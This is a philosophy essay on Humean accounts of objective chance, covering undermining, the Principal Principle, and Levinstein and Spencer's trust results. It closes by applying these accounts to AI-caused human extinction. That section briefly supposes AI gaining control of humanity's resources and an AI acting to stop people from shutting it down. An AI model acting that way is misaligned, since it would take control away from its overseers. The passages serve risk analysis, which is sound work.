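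Vranas (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, denies that there is a contradiction. Lewis claimed only that, in worlds like ours, chances depend on the mosaic. He allowed that other worlds might contain alien properties, some of which don't belong to particular points in space and time, and that chances might depend on something else in those worlds. Line 3 of the argument therefore shows only that H, T and F can't all be true in a world like ours. They might all be true in some other world, so line 4 doesn't follow.

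One might reply that we already know that we live in a world like ours. Vranas agrees, but argues that the same reasoning would require everyone to be certain that any false proposition is false. If a certain dead king wasn't left-handed, for example, everyone would have to be certain that he wasn't, just because we know that we live in our world. But we may not know which propositions are false in our world, and we may also not know which futures would undermine its chances.

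Vranas accepts that nobody should give any credence to the combination of H, T, F and the claim that F undermines T. Someone who follows the old Principle must therefore have some doubt, given H and T, that F is an undermining future. For tritium, a doubt of 1 in 10^1262 or less is enough. In the ten-toss world, however, the chance of getting a number of heads other than five is about 75%. On learning that the chance of heads is 1/2, a follower of the old Principle would have to believe to degree 0.75 or more that the Humean account is wrong about such histories. Vranas may be right that Lewis's two doctrines don't strictly contradict each other, but a convinced Humean still can't follow the old Principle in a small world.

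Ismael thinks the mistake was to suppose that T is true while using T to predict the future. People can use a theory by following it, without adding its truth as a premise. Part of the pattern that makes T true lies in the future, so people whose evidence comes from the past can never be certain of T. They should average the chances given by the competing theories, weighted by their credence in each, a rule Ismael calls the General Recipe. Similarly, whether a share is a good buy depends partly on the future, but investors can still use its past performance.

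The General Recipe doesn't remove every inconsistency by itself. Suppose someone is sure that history contains only ten coin tosses. She assigns credence 0.9 to the theory that the chance of heads is 1/2 and 0.1 to the theory that the coin always lands heads. By the General Recipe, her credence in ten heads should be (0.9 × 1/1,024) + (0.1 × 1), or about 0.1009. But if she is a Humean, she thinks that ten heads will come up if and only if the second theory is true, so her credence should be exactly 0.1. Ismael can reply that nobody is sure that history contains only ten tosses. More events might always follow, and a theory that assigns a chance to ten heads in a row needn't assign one to ten heads followed by nothing.

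Roberts defended a related view in *Undermining Undermined* (2001). Ismael likens it to the advice to follow the flow of traffic and never speed, which is impossible to obey when other cars are speeding but causes no trouble when none are. Both proposals work for people in our position. But Bhogal and Hicks think it too strong to say that nobody could ever rationally believe the true theory of chance, since the past gives us good evidence about the future. Even people who are unsure of a theory can ask what they should believe supposing it is true. Lewis's contradiction concerns that question, which the General Recipe doesn't answer.

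Halpin and Ward tried to keep Lewis's mosaic while denying that laws and chances are real features of the world. Briggs (2009), in *The big bad bug bites anti-realists about chance*, argues that this can't work, because the problem comes from Lewis's sparse picture of the world, not his realism about chance. The tritium case supports this. If the right half-life to use depends on the whole pattern of decays, some futures with positive probability will conflict with it, whether or not we call the half-life a real feature of the world.

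Dohrn also mentions Briggs's reservations about Roberts's and Ismael's proposals, and offers a different solution. He holds that a chance is always relative to a perspective, meaning the part of history up to some point. The chances at that point are the probabilities in the best system for that part alone. In the world with 40 tosses, the best system for the first 30 gives heads a chance of 1/2, and ten tails in a row a chance of 1/1,024. If the ten tails then occur and there is one more toss to come, its chance of heads is 1/3. The earlier chance is still correct for the earlier perspective, because later events cannot change the first 30 results.

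This removes the contradiction, but Dohrn has to give up Lewis's rule for how chances change over time. By that rule, the chance of heads on the extra toss after ten tails should still be 1/2, since the original theory treats the tosses as independent. Dohrn replies that the rule is still safe to use over periods that are short compared with the history so far. His account also weakens Hoefer's case for letting chance guide belief, which depended on chances being close to the frequencies over all of history, including the future. If chances depend only on the past, they may not be close to those frequencies.

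### When a one-off event can undermine its own chance

These philosophers mostly discuss coins and atoms, but we can extend their reasoning to events that happen only once. How far such an event can undermine its own chance seems to depend on how much of the relevant pattern it makes up.

In the extreme case, the event is the whole pattern. Suppose that a chance of 0.12 for unification summarised only whether the world's countries unite. If they do, the frequency is 1, and if they never do, it is 0. Either result would fit a chance of 0 or 1 better, so any chance between 0 and 1 is undermined whatever happens. The New Principle doesn't help, because calculating the chance of unification given T requires dividing by the chance of T. That chance is 0, since no outcome is compatible with T, so the recommended credence is undefined. This is a further reason to think that a best system would never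 include a special chance for one event.

Lewis's example of unobtainium, an imaginary element, is almost as extreme. Only two atoms of one of its isotopes ever exist, and they last 4.8 and 6.1 microseconds. Exactly half of them have decayed after 4.8 microseconds, but Lewis thought that we can infer next to nothing about the isotope's half-life from this. Dohrn adds that a simple general theory of atomic nuclei might still supply a half-life, possibly one other than 4.8 microseconds. That half-life would be fairly safe from undermining, because it would depend on the behaviour of many other atoms.

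A one-off event may also belong to a slightly wider class. Suppose a new type of rocket flies only once, but shares its engine with four others, two of which failed. The frequency of failure is 3/5 if the new rocket fails and 2/5 if it doesn't, so one outcome moves the frequency by 0.2. If the best system set the chance equal to the frequency, anyone who knew the earlier results and learned that the chance of failure was 0.6 could infer that the rocket would fail. Their credence in failure should then be 0.6 under the old Principle and 1 under the New Principle. If the best system instead set the chance at the round number 1/2, which is close to both frequencies, the chance would not reveal the outcome. In a class of 1,000, one outcome moves the frequency by only 0.001, and the problem practically disappears. The single spin of the 234-slot roulette wheel avoids the problem for the same reason,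 as it is one of a vast number of roulette spins.

If the chance comes from physics, a single large-scale event barely affects it. A war involves an enormous number of microscopic events, but these can fit the laws of physics just as well as peacetime events do. So if the best system is the Mentaculus and it gives unification a chance of 0.12, the chance should still be 0.12 whether or not the countries unite. But if two systems are nearly tied, as with the patient who takes 200 units of a drug, a single outcome could decide which system is best.

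An event that ends human history also cuts short the record on which pattern-based chances depend. Suppose that humanity will go through 100 dangerous crises if it survives them all. If the fifth ends human history, the catastrophe frequency is one in five, or 0.2. If all 100 pass safely, it is 0. Changing one outcome in an ordinary series of 100 events moves the frequency by 0.01, but here the change is 0.2 because the catastrophe also removes the 95 crises that would have followed.

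An event that ends human history can also affect the chances of things unrelated to it. A type of aircraft that would have made millions of flights might make only three. On Hoefer's account, three flights would be too few to form a stable pattern of their own, so the type might not have its own chance of crashing. Chances from physics are affected much less, because atoms keep decaying when there are no people left.

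On Dohrn's account, the outcome of the fifth crisis can't undermine the chance it had beforehand, because that chance depends only on what came before. But the earlier record of four crises and no catastrophes, by itself, best fits a zero chance of catastrophe, so any higher chance would have to come from a wider pattern or from physics.

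## Whether the New Principle leaves chance a guide to action

The New Principle removes the contradiction in Lewis's account by matching credence to the chance conditional on the true theory of chance. Levinstein and Spencer (2024), in *Bigger, Badder Bugs*, call this the informed chance, and it can differ from the ordinary chance. In the ten-toss world, for example, the chance of heads on the first two tosses was 1/4, but the informed chance was 2/9. They object that a rule about informed chances puts too little constraint on how people respond to ordinary chances, because it allows a rational person to treat a high chance of winning as a sign that she will lose.

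### When a high chance is bad news

One example has only two possible worlds, Win and Lose. Someone's lottery ticket wins in the first and loses in the second. In each world, the other world has a chance of 0.9, so the chance that the ticket wins is 0.1 in Win and 0.9 in Lose. The ticket-holder starts with a credence of 0.5 in each world. If she learns that the chance of winning is 0.9, she can infer that she is in Lose, and her credence in winning drops to 0. The New Principle gives the same result, because the chance of Win, given that the world is Lose, is also 0. She should therefore hope to hear that her chance of winning is low, since that would mean she is in Win.

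Levinstein and Spencer find this absurd. Lewis thought that, other things being equal, a ticket should be worth more to us the greater we think its chance of winning. The ticket-holder instead treats chance as an anti-expert. For a proposition A and a threshold *x*, this means that

Cr(A | Ch(A) ≥ *x*) < *x* and Cr(A | Ch(A) < *x*) ≥ *x*.

If A is the proposition that the ticket wins and *x* is 0.5, her two credences are 0 and 1.

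No sensible best system would assign these chances, because swapping them between the two worlds would improve the fit in both. The example shows only that the New Principle doesn't forbid anti-expertise. To challenge Humean accounts, Levinstein and Spencer need cases of anti-expertise that a best system could plausibly produce.

### Simple Trust and Total Trust

They look for a rule that excludes anti-expertise but demands less than the Principal Principle. The weakest candidate is Simple Trust:

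Cr(A | Ch(A) ≥ *x*) ≥ *x*.

Simple Trust requires someone who learns only that the chance of A is at least *x* to believe A to degree *x* or more. Suppose we swap the chances, so that Win and Lose each assign themselves a chance of 0.9. On learning that the chance of winning is 0.9, the ticket-holder becomes certain that she will win. She violates the Principal Principle, which requires a credence of exactly 0.9, but she satisfies Simple Trust. A Humean who has given up the Principal Principle might therefore hope to keep Simple Trust.

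Levinstein's *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* (2023) argues for a rule of this kind by considering the accuracy of credences, or how close they come to the truth. On the usual measures of accuracy, Simple Trust holds exactly when no rational person expects her own credences to be more accurate than the chances, whatever the chances are. Barrett and Chen mention a general worry that accuracy arguments for following chance may rely on norms that already assume we should follow it.

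Simple Trust still allows some strange choices. In an example from Kevin Dorst, Levinstein and three colleagues, there are three possible worlds and a bet with a different payoff in each:

| World | Person's credence | Chances of worlds 1, 2 and 3 | Payoff of the bet | Average payoff by the chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | +29 | +6.9 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | −3 | +0.3 |
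| 3 | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | −13 | +0.6 |

Whichever world is actual, its chances favour the bet. But by the person's own credences, the bet loses 0.26 on average, so she turns it down. She still satisfies Simple Trust for every proposition about which world is actual.

Total Trust prevents this by covering quantities as well as propositions. Let X be a quantity with a value in each possible world, such as the payoff of a bet. Let E_Ch(X) be the average of those values weighted by the chances, and E_Cr(X) the average weighted by someone's credences. Total Trust requires that

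E_Cr(X | E_Ch(X) ≥ *x*) ≥ *x*.

If X is 1 when A is true and 0 when it is false, this becomes Simple Trust.

Total Trust holds exactly when it is always rational to let the chances make one's choices. Suppose someone can take either a bet with payoff X or a fixed sum *x*. If she lets the chances decide, she takes the bet in just those worlds where E_Ch(X) is at least *x*. This policy differs from always taking the fixed sum only in those worlds, so it is a good policy only if she expects X to be at least *x* conditional on being in one of them, which is what Total Trust requires.

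The converse also holds. For any two options, let X be the payoff of one minus the payoff of the other, and let *x* be 0. Total Trust then guarantees that switching to an option whenever the chances favour it won't reduce the agent's expected payoff. Dorst, Levinstein and their colleagues proved that the equivalence holds for any number of options.

Total Trust is still much weaker than the old Principle. It doesn't even require a person's credence to equal her average of the possible chances. If there are only two possible worlds, and the chance of the first is 0.9 in that world and 0.2 in the other, someone with a credence of 0.5 in each can satisfy Total Trust, although her average chance for the first world is 0.55.

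### Six tosses of a coin

Levinstein and Spencer argue that Humean chances fail even Simple Trust. In a world of six tosses, suppose for now that the chance of heads always equals its frequency, and consider the proposition that the coin lands heads either twice or four times. If it actually lands heads three times, the chance of heads is 1/2 and the proposition has a chance of

15/64 + 15/64 ≈ 0.47.

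If the coin lands heads twice, the chance of heads is 1/3. Two heads then have a chance of 0.33 and four heads a chance of 0.08, so the proposition that the coin lands heads two or four times has a chance of about 0.41. By symmetry, the same is true if there are four heads. With any other number of heads, the proposition's chance is lower.

So the proposition has its highest chance only in histories where it is false. Someone who learns that its chance is at least 0.45 can infer that there are exactly three heads, so her credence in the proposition should be 0, but Simple Trust requires it to be at least 0.45. Suppose she can pay 45 pence for a ticket that returns a pound if there are two or four heads. If she uses the chance to decide whether to buy, she will buy the ticket only when it is certain to lose.

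A best system might not give every history a chance of heads that matches its frequency of heads. It might summarise an orderly history such as HHTTTT without using chances. Levinstein and Spencer therefore assume only that for each number *m* from 0 to 6, there is some history in which the tosses are independent and the chance of heads is *m*/6. They pick one history with two heads and a 1/3 chance of heads, and another with four heads and a 2/3 chance. The proposition that one of these two histories is actual has a chance of 0.031 where the chance of heads is 1/2, but only 0.027 in the two histories themselves. Learning that the proposition's chance is at least 0.03 therefore rules out both histories.

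A Humean can't avoid this problem by letting the chance of heads differ from the frequency in some histories. Suppose a particular history of six tosses contains two heads, and the chance of heads in that history is 1/2. If that history occurs, its chance is 0.016, but its chance is 0.022 if the chance of heads is 1/3. Learning that its chance is at least 0.02 therefore rules it out. The same reasoning works for any number of tosses above four.

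### A result about long series

The six-toss argument needs a chance of heads for every possible frequency. Levinstein and Spencer replace this with weaker assumptions and show that they conflict with Total Trust. Call a history coin-like if its tosses are independent and all have the same chance of heads. In plain words, the main assumptions about series with an even number of tosses are:

- Some history in which half the tosses land heads is coin-like, with a chance of heads of 1/2.
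- For every number of heads from a quarter to half of the tosses, at least one history with that number is coin-like.
- Swapping heads and tails throughout a coin-like history swaps their chances.
- Coin-like histories don't become vanishingly rare as the series grows. In every long enough series, if any history with a given number of heads is coin-like, then at least some fixed share of them are, and this share can be as small as we like.

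Two technical conditions also apply. The first is that, if n is the lowest number of heads at which the chance is still 1/2, some history with n − 1 heads is also coin-like. The second excludes odd cases in which histories with few heads have chances that make a run of all heads quite likely.

It follows that if any rational person totally trusts the chances, then the chance of heads is 1/2 in every long enough coin-like history, except possibly those in which all the tosses land the same way. If an irregular series of a million tosses with 250,000 heads is coin-like, its chance of heads would have to be 1/2, although the number of heads is 500 standard deviations below the expected number for that chance. No scientist would accept that, so a Humean who grants the assumptions has to give up Total Trust.

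A simpler case with ten tosses shows how such a conflict arises. Suppose again that the chance of heads equals the frequency, and that someone adopts the chances from a history with one head as her credences, so she gives each toss a 0.1 probability of landing heads. If she then learns that there are at least nine heads, her credence that all ten tosses land heads should rise to only 0.1/9.1, or 0.011. But she can work out that the chance of heads must be 0.9 or 1, so the chance of ten heads given at least nine is at least 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. Total Trust also applies when the credences and the chances are conditioned on the same information, so it requires her credence to be at least 0.47.

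This person has very unusual credences, but her case matters for everyone else. Dorst, Levinstein and their colleagues proved that a rational person can totally trust the chances only if anyone who adopted one of the possible sets of chances as her credences would totally trust them too. Levinstein and Spencer conjecture, but haven't proved, that the same is true of Simple Trust.

### Rounder numbers and richer worlds

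Humeans might reply that six tosses are too few to support a chance of exactly 1/3, since round numbers count in a system's favor. Levinstein and Spencer answer that Humeans already limit how far chances can be from frequencies, and this reply would require them to limit how close they can be too. The second limit is hard to accept because scientists often find chances by fitting a curve to observed frequencies.

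Rounding also helps less than one might expect. Suppose that in a world of 100 tosses, a best system can set the chance of heads only at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. A particular history with 44 heads is about 1.48 times as probable if the chance of heads is 0.4 as if it is 0.5. If the best system for this history sets the chance at 0.5, worlds where the chance is 0.4 give the history a higher chance than it gives itself, and learning that the history has that higher chance would rule it out. If the system sets the chance at 0.4, the mirror-image history with 56 heads should get 0.6, and the pair raises the same problem as in the six-toss case. The chance that one of the two is actual is 2 × (1/2)^100 where the chance of heads is 0.5, but only about 1.49 × (1/2)^100 in either of the two histories.

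A more promising reply is that a history with 44 heads has no exact chance of heads. Two systems are nearly tied as the best system for that history, so a Humean who accepts unsharp chances could say that the chance is a range from 0.4 to 0.5. The proofs assume exact chances, and Levinstein and Spencer list worlds without exact chances among the cases that still need work.

Infinite series are on the same list. Our world also differs from a series of tosses in many other ways, and its best system would surely not treat it as one. Levinstein and Spencer suspect from working with the models that larger and more complex worlds make things harder for Humeans, but they have not proved it. Some of their results carry over to worlds that differ in how many tosses they contain, as long as people should still trust the chances after learning the number. So it isn't enough to point out, as Ismael might,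 that nobody knows how much history is left. Nor can a Humean simply say, with Vranas, that in other worlds chances may depend on something besides the mosaic, because we can ask whether people should trust the chances on the supposition that Humeanism is true.

### Trusting a chance about one event

The counterexamples concern propositions about the whole of history, some of which have extremely small chances. In the world of 100 tosses, the problematic pair has a chance of about 1 in 10^30, and nobody will ever need to bet on it. Humeans could therefore require trust only for less sweeping propositions, as Hoefer applied the Principal Principle only to small parts of the pattern.

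It is easy to keep trusting chance about a single toss. Suppose that the chance of heads equals the frequency in the six-toss world, and that someone thinks every order of the results is equally likely for any given number of heads. If she learns that the chance of heads is 1/3, she knows that there are two heads, so her credence in heads on any given toss is 2/6. For two tosses, her credence can fall slightly short of the chance. If she is almost certain that there will be three heads in all, learning that the chance of heads on both of the first two tosses is at least 0.25 leaves her credence in that outcome near 0.2. In a long history, this shortfall practically disappears.

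One-off events that affect their own chances threaten trust less than they threaten the Principal Principle. If the outcome of one event decides between two systems that are otherwise tied, its occurrence favours whichever system gave it the higher chance. For the patient who takes 200 units of the drug, the chance of illness would then be 0.87 if illness follows and 0.67 if it doesn't. Someone who knew all this and learned that the chance was 0.87 could be certain of illness. Simple Trust allows that certainty, although the old Principle forbids it. The proposition that there are two or four heads is different because it combines histories that move the chance of heads in opposite directions.

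Levinstein and Spencer would reject this restriction, since they think it should always be rational to let the chances decide. But a Humean can reasonably ask why a guide to life has to be reliable about bets that nobody could make. The proofs give us very little reason to distrust a chance of 0.12 for the unification of the world's countries, because that outcome hardly affects which system is best. There is still a separate doubt about whether the Mentaculus is accurate for unprecedented events.

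Another defence can draw on Bhogal and Hicks, who think the chances don't reflect the truth of Humeanism. A convinced Humean therefore knows something that the chances leave out, and she should conditionalise on it before following them. Ignoring a chance of 0.47 that there will be two or four heads may then be no stranger than ignoring a chance of 0.5 after seeing the coin land. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a person who has seen the coin has learned something about the toss, whereas the Humean has learned only what the chance is. Bhogal and Hicks also point out that physicists don't expect a system's chances to depend on whether anything else exists. On a Humean account, though, a series of six tosses rules out other chances only if it is the whole of history.

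Philosophers have not settled on a reply to the two proofs, and recent work has mostly concerned related questions. In their 2026 draft *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Dewar and Weatherall argue that Humeans can't explain why local experiments should lead to knowledge of laws that hold everywhere. An abstract in the University of Oxford's listing for *The Jowett Society* (2025) reports Gordon Belot's result that agents with limited computing power can't obey several rules similar to the Principal Principle. The talk considers hybrid theories in which best-system probabilities depend partly on a person's own inductive assumptions.

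The alternatives to Humeanism also have problems. Schwarz, in *Chen on our access to the physical laws*, argues that someone who treats chances as primitive must postulate that they should guide belief and must add further principles connecting laws to events. A Humean needs to assume only that the mosaic has a simple and informative summary. An anti-Humean can keep the old Principle, which implies Simple Trust, but may be unable to explain why it is true.

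### Keeping the mosaic without the reduction

Ismael proposes a half-Humean view, on which nothing exists beyond the mosaic, but a statement about chance is a hedged guess about cases we haven't observed as well as a description of a pattern in the mosaic. The steady ratio of girls to boys in Hoefer's school yearbook is part of the mosaic, but someone who bets on the sex of a pupil picked at random also assumes that the regularity will hold for that pupil. Such an assumption isn't always sensible. For example, a gambler might notice that a roulette wheel's results look random but know that someone is controlling them with a lever under the table.

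Ismael separates two ideas in Lewis's work, that chances are recommended credences and that they are patterns in the mosaic. She keeps the first and treats the patterns as the basis for the recommendation. The best-system method then becomes a way of making inductive guesses from the part of the mosaic we know. *The Tension in Humeanism* argues for this change on the grounds that anyone who needed guidance from the Humean laws could not know them.

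Levinstein and Spencer's proofs assume that each complete history fixes the chances, and the half-Humean rejects that assumption. In the six-toss world, a person can judge that the chance of heads is 1/2 without ruling out two heads or four, because her judgement doesn't imply that exactly three tosses will land heads. Her credence in two or four heads can then be 0.47, as the old Principle requires. Barry Ward made a similar proposal in *Projecting Chances* (2005). He treats claims about chance as norms and attributes the paradox to Humean supervenience, not to Humeanism in general. Briggs objects to Ward that the conflict returns if the right number still depends on the whole pattern, but this objection has less force against a guess based only on what people know so far.

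Opponents will ask what justifies the guess if nothing in the world makes past patterns continue. Ismael replies that every explanation has to stop somewhere, and doubts that adding primitive laws or chances would explain much. Even if that reply succeeds, the half-Humean has given up the idea that the mosaic alone settles what the chances are. This makes little practical difference for coins, because we can detect a bad guess by tossing the coin more times. But two people could use different, equally sensible methods to recommend credences of 0.12 and 0.3 in the unification of the world's countries, while agreeing about every particular fact in history. On this view, there might be no other fact for either of them to be wrong about.

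## Applying the accounts to AI catastrophe

Many people have published estimates of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports figures from researchers and executives ranging from about 10% to 99.99%. Such a figure could describe an objective chance, or only how worried somebody is. Whether there is an objective chance depends on exactly what the event is and on whether a best system would cover it.

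### Stating the proposition

Human extinction can happen only once, so the proposition that AI causes it before 2100 concerns an unrepeatable event. But the proposition isn't yet precise enough to have a definite chance.

We have to decide what counts as AI causing extinction. An AI system might kill people against its developers' wishes, a terrorist might use one to design a virus, or a faulty warning system might set off a nuclear war. Suppose we divide the possible histories that lead to the present macrostate into 1,000 groups of equal volume, and humanity dies out by 2100 in 60 of them: 20 through uncontrolled AI, 25 through people who use AI as a weapon, and 15 through wars that AI systems help to start. The chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 is 0.02 if only uncontrolled AI counts, 0.045 if its use as a weapon counts too, and 0.06 if we include the wars. Axios notes that some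 published estimates, often called "p(doom)", also cover the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

The starting date matters because chances change over time. If the chance of extinction by AI were a steady 0.1% a year, the chance that it happens before 2100 would be about 7% at the start of 2027 and 2.3% at the start of 2077. Two forecasters who make predictions several years apart are therefore estimating slightly different chances, even if they use the same deadline.

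Deciding what to take as given is harder for AI than for asteroids. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) compares the two. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it, and we need that number to decide whether to prepare. AI has no such baseline, because it would not exist without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions.

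People's responses to the danger do not prevent an AI catastrophe from having a chance on Lewis's account, or on Albert and Loewer's, because the chance at a given time already covers every possible response, weighted by how likely it is. These responses are more of a problem for Hoefer, who needs a definite setup, and for a government that wants to know how much difference a new law would make. In what follows, the proposition is that AI of any kind, including AI that people use as a weapon, causes the death of every human being before 2100. Its chance is taken at the start of 2027, given the state of the world then.

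### Asteroids and wars

Asteroid impacts are probably the best understood threat to humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor explain how scientists estimate the risk. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, then extend the relationship to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

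In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the probability of an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hitting Earth in an average century is about 1 in 6,000. For the next hundred years, he estimates 1 in 120,000, because astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids and none of those found is on course to hit us.

Hoefer can accept 1 in 6,000 as a chance, since impacts follow a stable pattern over a very long time. On Lewis's account, it is probably not the chance of an impact this century. Gravity almost completely fixes where a large asteroid will be over the next few decades, so the chance of a collision is already very close to 0 or 1, whether or not anyone has seen the asteroid. The same is true on the Mentaculus, because the present macrostate includes the position and speed of a large rock. Ord's 1 in 120,000 is then a well-supported credence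 that the chance is close to 1 rather than 0. So the probability that scientists publish for an event need not be its chance, even when the event falls under well-known physical laws.

Wars have no comparable physical theory, but they do show a statistical pattern. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He found that their timing and sizes were consistent with a very simple model, first proposed by the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson. New wars begin at a constant average rate, which works out at one every 1.91 years. Their sizes follow a power law, on which larger wars become rarer in a regular way. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the proportion that reach *x* deaths or more is

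(*x* / 7,061)^(−0.53).

A tenfold increase in deaths therefore makes a war about 30% as common, however large the war was to start with.

We can use the formula to estimate how often a war as large as the Second World War should occur. At one war every 1.91 years, about 52 begin in a century. Of the 95 wars in the data, 51 were above the threshold, so we should expect about 28 such wars per century. The Second World War had 16,634,907 recorded battle deaths, and according to the formula about 1.6% of the 28 would be at least as large. That gives 0.46 wars per century, or a probability of about 0.37 that at least one occurs. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fits many versions of the model to resampled data instead of using a single best fit, and gets 0.43.

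The main dispute is about whether the pattern has changed. A large war (at least 26,625 battle deaths) began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. But when Clauset simulated histories in which nothing had changed, 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled all the battle-death figures, not only the largest, and concluded that the series was less stable than earlier research suggested. It found 1950 to be the most likely point at which wars became less deadly. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) also detected changes, including some in the early to mid-nineteenth century. Clauset concedes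 that 95 wars are few for such a test, so his failure to find a change is weak evidence that there was none.

Hoefer's account requires stability, so a change in the sizes of wars would affect whether a very large war has a chance. If Clauset is right, the system could include a rule that gives such a war a chance of about 0.43 per century. If the sizes of wars changed around 1950, the system might need a separate rule for each period, and the later rule would be based on far fewer wars.

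*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the pattern by examining how battle deaths changed from one year of a conflict to the next. Fighting was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier as to subside by the same factor, although the largest civil wars tended to die down. A model that combined these changes with data on how often wars begin and how long they last reproduced the sizes of civil wars. With more intense fighting, it also reproduced the sizes of wars between states over the past 200 years. Models without escalation produced too few large wars. This makes war look a little like one of Hoefer's stochastic machines, in which many irregular changes produce a regular overall distribution. The same changes make it extremely hard to predict how large any particular war will become.

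The pattern in past wars covers a war as large as the Second World War, but it is doubtful that it covers a war that kills everyone. Eight billion deaths would be about 480 times the battle deaths of the Second World War. If the curve is extended that far, the formula gives such a war a probability of about 1.7% per century, and varying Clauset's exponent by its standard error of 0.07 in either direction gives a range from 0.7% to 4.5%. But the curve may not continue that far, since it describes battle deaths and the world has far fewer than eight billion soldiers. The extrapolation is like the case of the patient who takes 200 units of a drug when everyone else takes ten or fewer.

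### Candidate patterns for AI

One obvious reference class for AI catastrophe is new technologies. If history contains 1,000 major technologies and AI causes human extinction, the frequency of extinction in the class is 1 in 1,000. If neither AI nor anything else in the class does, it is 0. Someone might instead compare AI with about 20 technologies that transformed whole economies, such as electricity and the steam engine. The frequency is then either 1 in 20 or 0. Because humanity can die out only once, the frequency in any such class depends entirely on the size of the class and whether extinction happens, so it doesn't measure how dangerous technologies are.

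Species extinction looks like a more promising reference class because it has happened many times. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which would give humanity about a 1 in 14,000 chance of dying out in any 73-year period. But the species in that record died out for other reasons, such as changes in climate or competition from animals they had not created. We could narrow the class to species that encountered a more intelligent competitor, usually humans. The extinction rate would then be far higher, but this assumes that AI systems will threaten us roughly as we threatened mammoths, which is much of what people disagree about.

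In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes of this sort while accepting that AI with superhuman general abilities would be unprecedented. Depending on the class, the estimated probability of AI gaining control of the resources humans now control ranges from 5% to 60%. This range may be a sensible starting point for someone who has to form an opinion, but it doesn't show that there is one stable pattern behind the classes, which Hoefer's account requires.

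We could try to imitate Clauset and fit a curve to the number of deaths in industrial accidents, but even the deadliest fall far short of extinction. The Banqiao dam failure in China in 1975 killed an estimated 26,000 to 240,000 people, so the curve would have to cover events more than 30,000 times larger to include extinction. Accidents also tend to stop by themselves. The water from a burst dam drains away, whereas people fear that an advanced AI system might act to prevent anyone from stopping it.

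The pattern best suited to ground a chance of AI catastrophe may not exist yet. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert on its panel gives a 62% probability that by 2050 AI will have caused an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If hundreds of such events occur, their sizes might follow a curve as regular as the one for wars. A Humean best system summarises the future as well as the past, so if that pattern will exist, the rule describing it already belongs to the best system, though nobody can know this now. Applying the rule to extinction would still require a very long extrapolation, and extinction would itself cut the record short.

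### What each account implies

On Lewis's account, the chance that AI causes extinction before 2100 depends on fundamental physics. If the fundamental laws are deterministic, the chance is either 0 or 1. If they are probabilistic, it is very likely somewhere in between, because tiny random events can have large consequences over 73 years. They can affect the weather and even which children are born, and so who will be running governments and AI companies in the 2070s. But the chance might still be close to 1 if almost every possible set of leaders would build the same dangerous systems, or close to 0 if almost every set would avoid building them.

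A determinist could use Lewis's counterfeit chance instead, but counterfeit chance depends on what people could feasibly find out beforehand, which is a bigger problem for AI than for coins. Researchers can test today's systems but not those of 2070, and how much they could learn depends on how much time and money they spend. The counterfeit chance of catastrophe might be 0.2 if we allow for one year of research and 0.01 if we allow twenty.

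The Mentaculus assigns a probability to any proposition that picks out a reasonably definite set of microstates, whatever the fundamental laws turn out to be. The simulated judge whom Albert used to identify successful dinner parties could easily check whether any humans were left. The judge would find it harder to determine whether AI had caused their deaths, since it would need to know what would have happened without AI.

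An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, which computers store as minute electric charges. It isn't clear whether the present macrostate includes those charges. Two data centres could look identical and have the same temperature while one contained a harmless model and the other a dangerous one. Suppose that dangerous weights are present in a fifth of the histories compatible with a coarse description of the world, and that extinction follows in 22% of those histories and in 2% of the rest. Given the coarse description, the chance of extinction is (0.2 × 0.22) + (0.8 × 0.02) = 0.06. Given a description that includes the weights, it is either 0.22 or 0.02. What is stored in a distant computer makes no difference to a coin toss, but it could matter more than almost anything else to whether an AI catastrophe happens. Albert and Loewer could include the weights in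 the macrostate, which seems reasonable because people can read them. They would still have to say which other microscopic details to include, since the intentions of the people who control the AI are also stored in tiny physical structures.

Once we fix the macrostate, AI catastrophe has a chance, unless the smooth distributions Albert considers give it different probabilities. But nobody can calculate that chance, or even say whether it is nearer to 0.001 or 0.5.

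Hoefer's account probably doesn't assign a chance to human extinction from AI. No symmetry divides the possibilities into equal cases, as on a roulette wheel, and none of the candidate classes has a stable record of events that are similar enough. Extinction would also depend on a series of steps, such as the development of a certain kind of system, a company's decision to release it and a failure to shut it down. Even if some of these steps have chances, Hoefer thinks free decisions typically don't. A smaller AI catastrophe might have a chance if harmful AI accidents become common, just as a war on the scale of the Second World War may have one now.

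On the better best system account, the proposition has a chance only relative to a science that covers it. The study of war has Richardson's model, though researchers disagree about how stable its pattern is. AI researchers have also found some reliable regularities, such as how a model's errors decrease as its developers use more data and computing power. But those regularities concern the performance of AI systems. To yield a chance of extinction, they would have to be combined with equally reliable regularities about how companies, governments and armies respond, which researchers have not yet found in any science. If a future science included them, the chance would be relative to that science's vocabulary, and a science that classed advanced AI with weapons might give a different chance from one that classed it with new species.

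### What published probabilities claim to be

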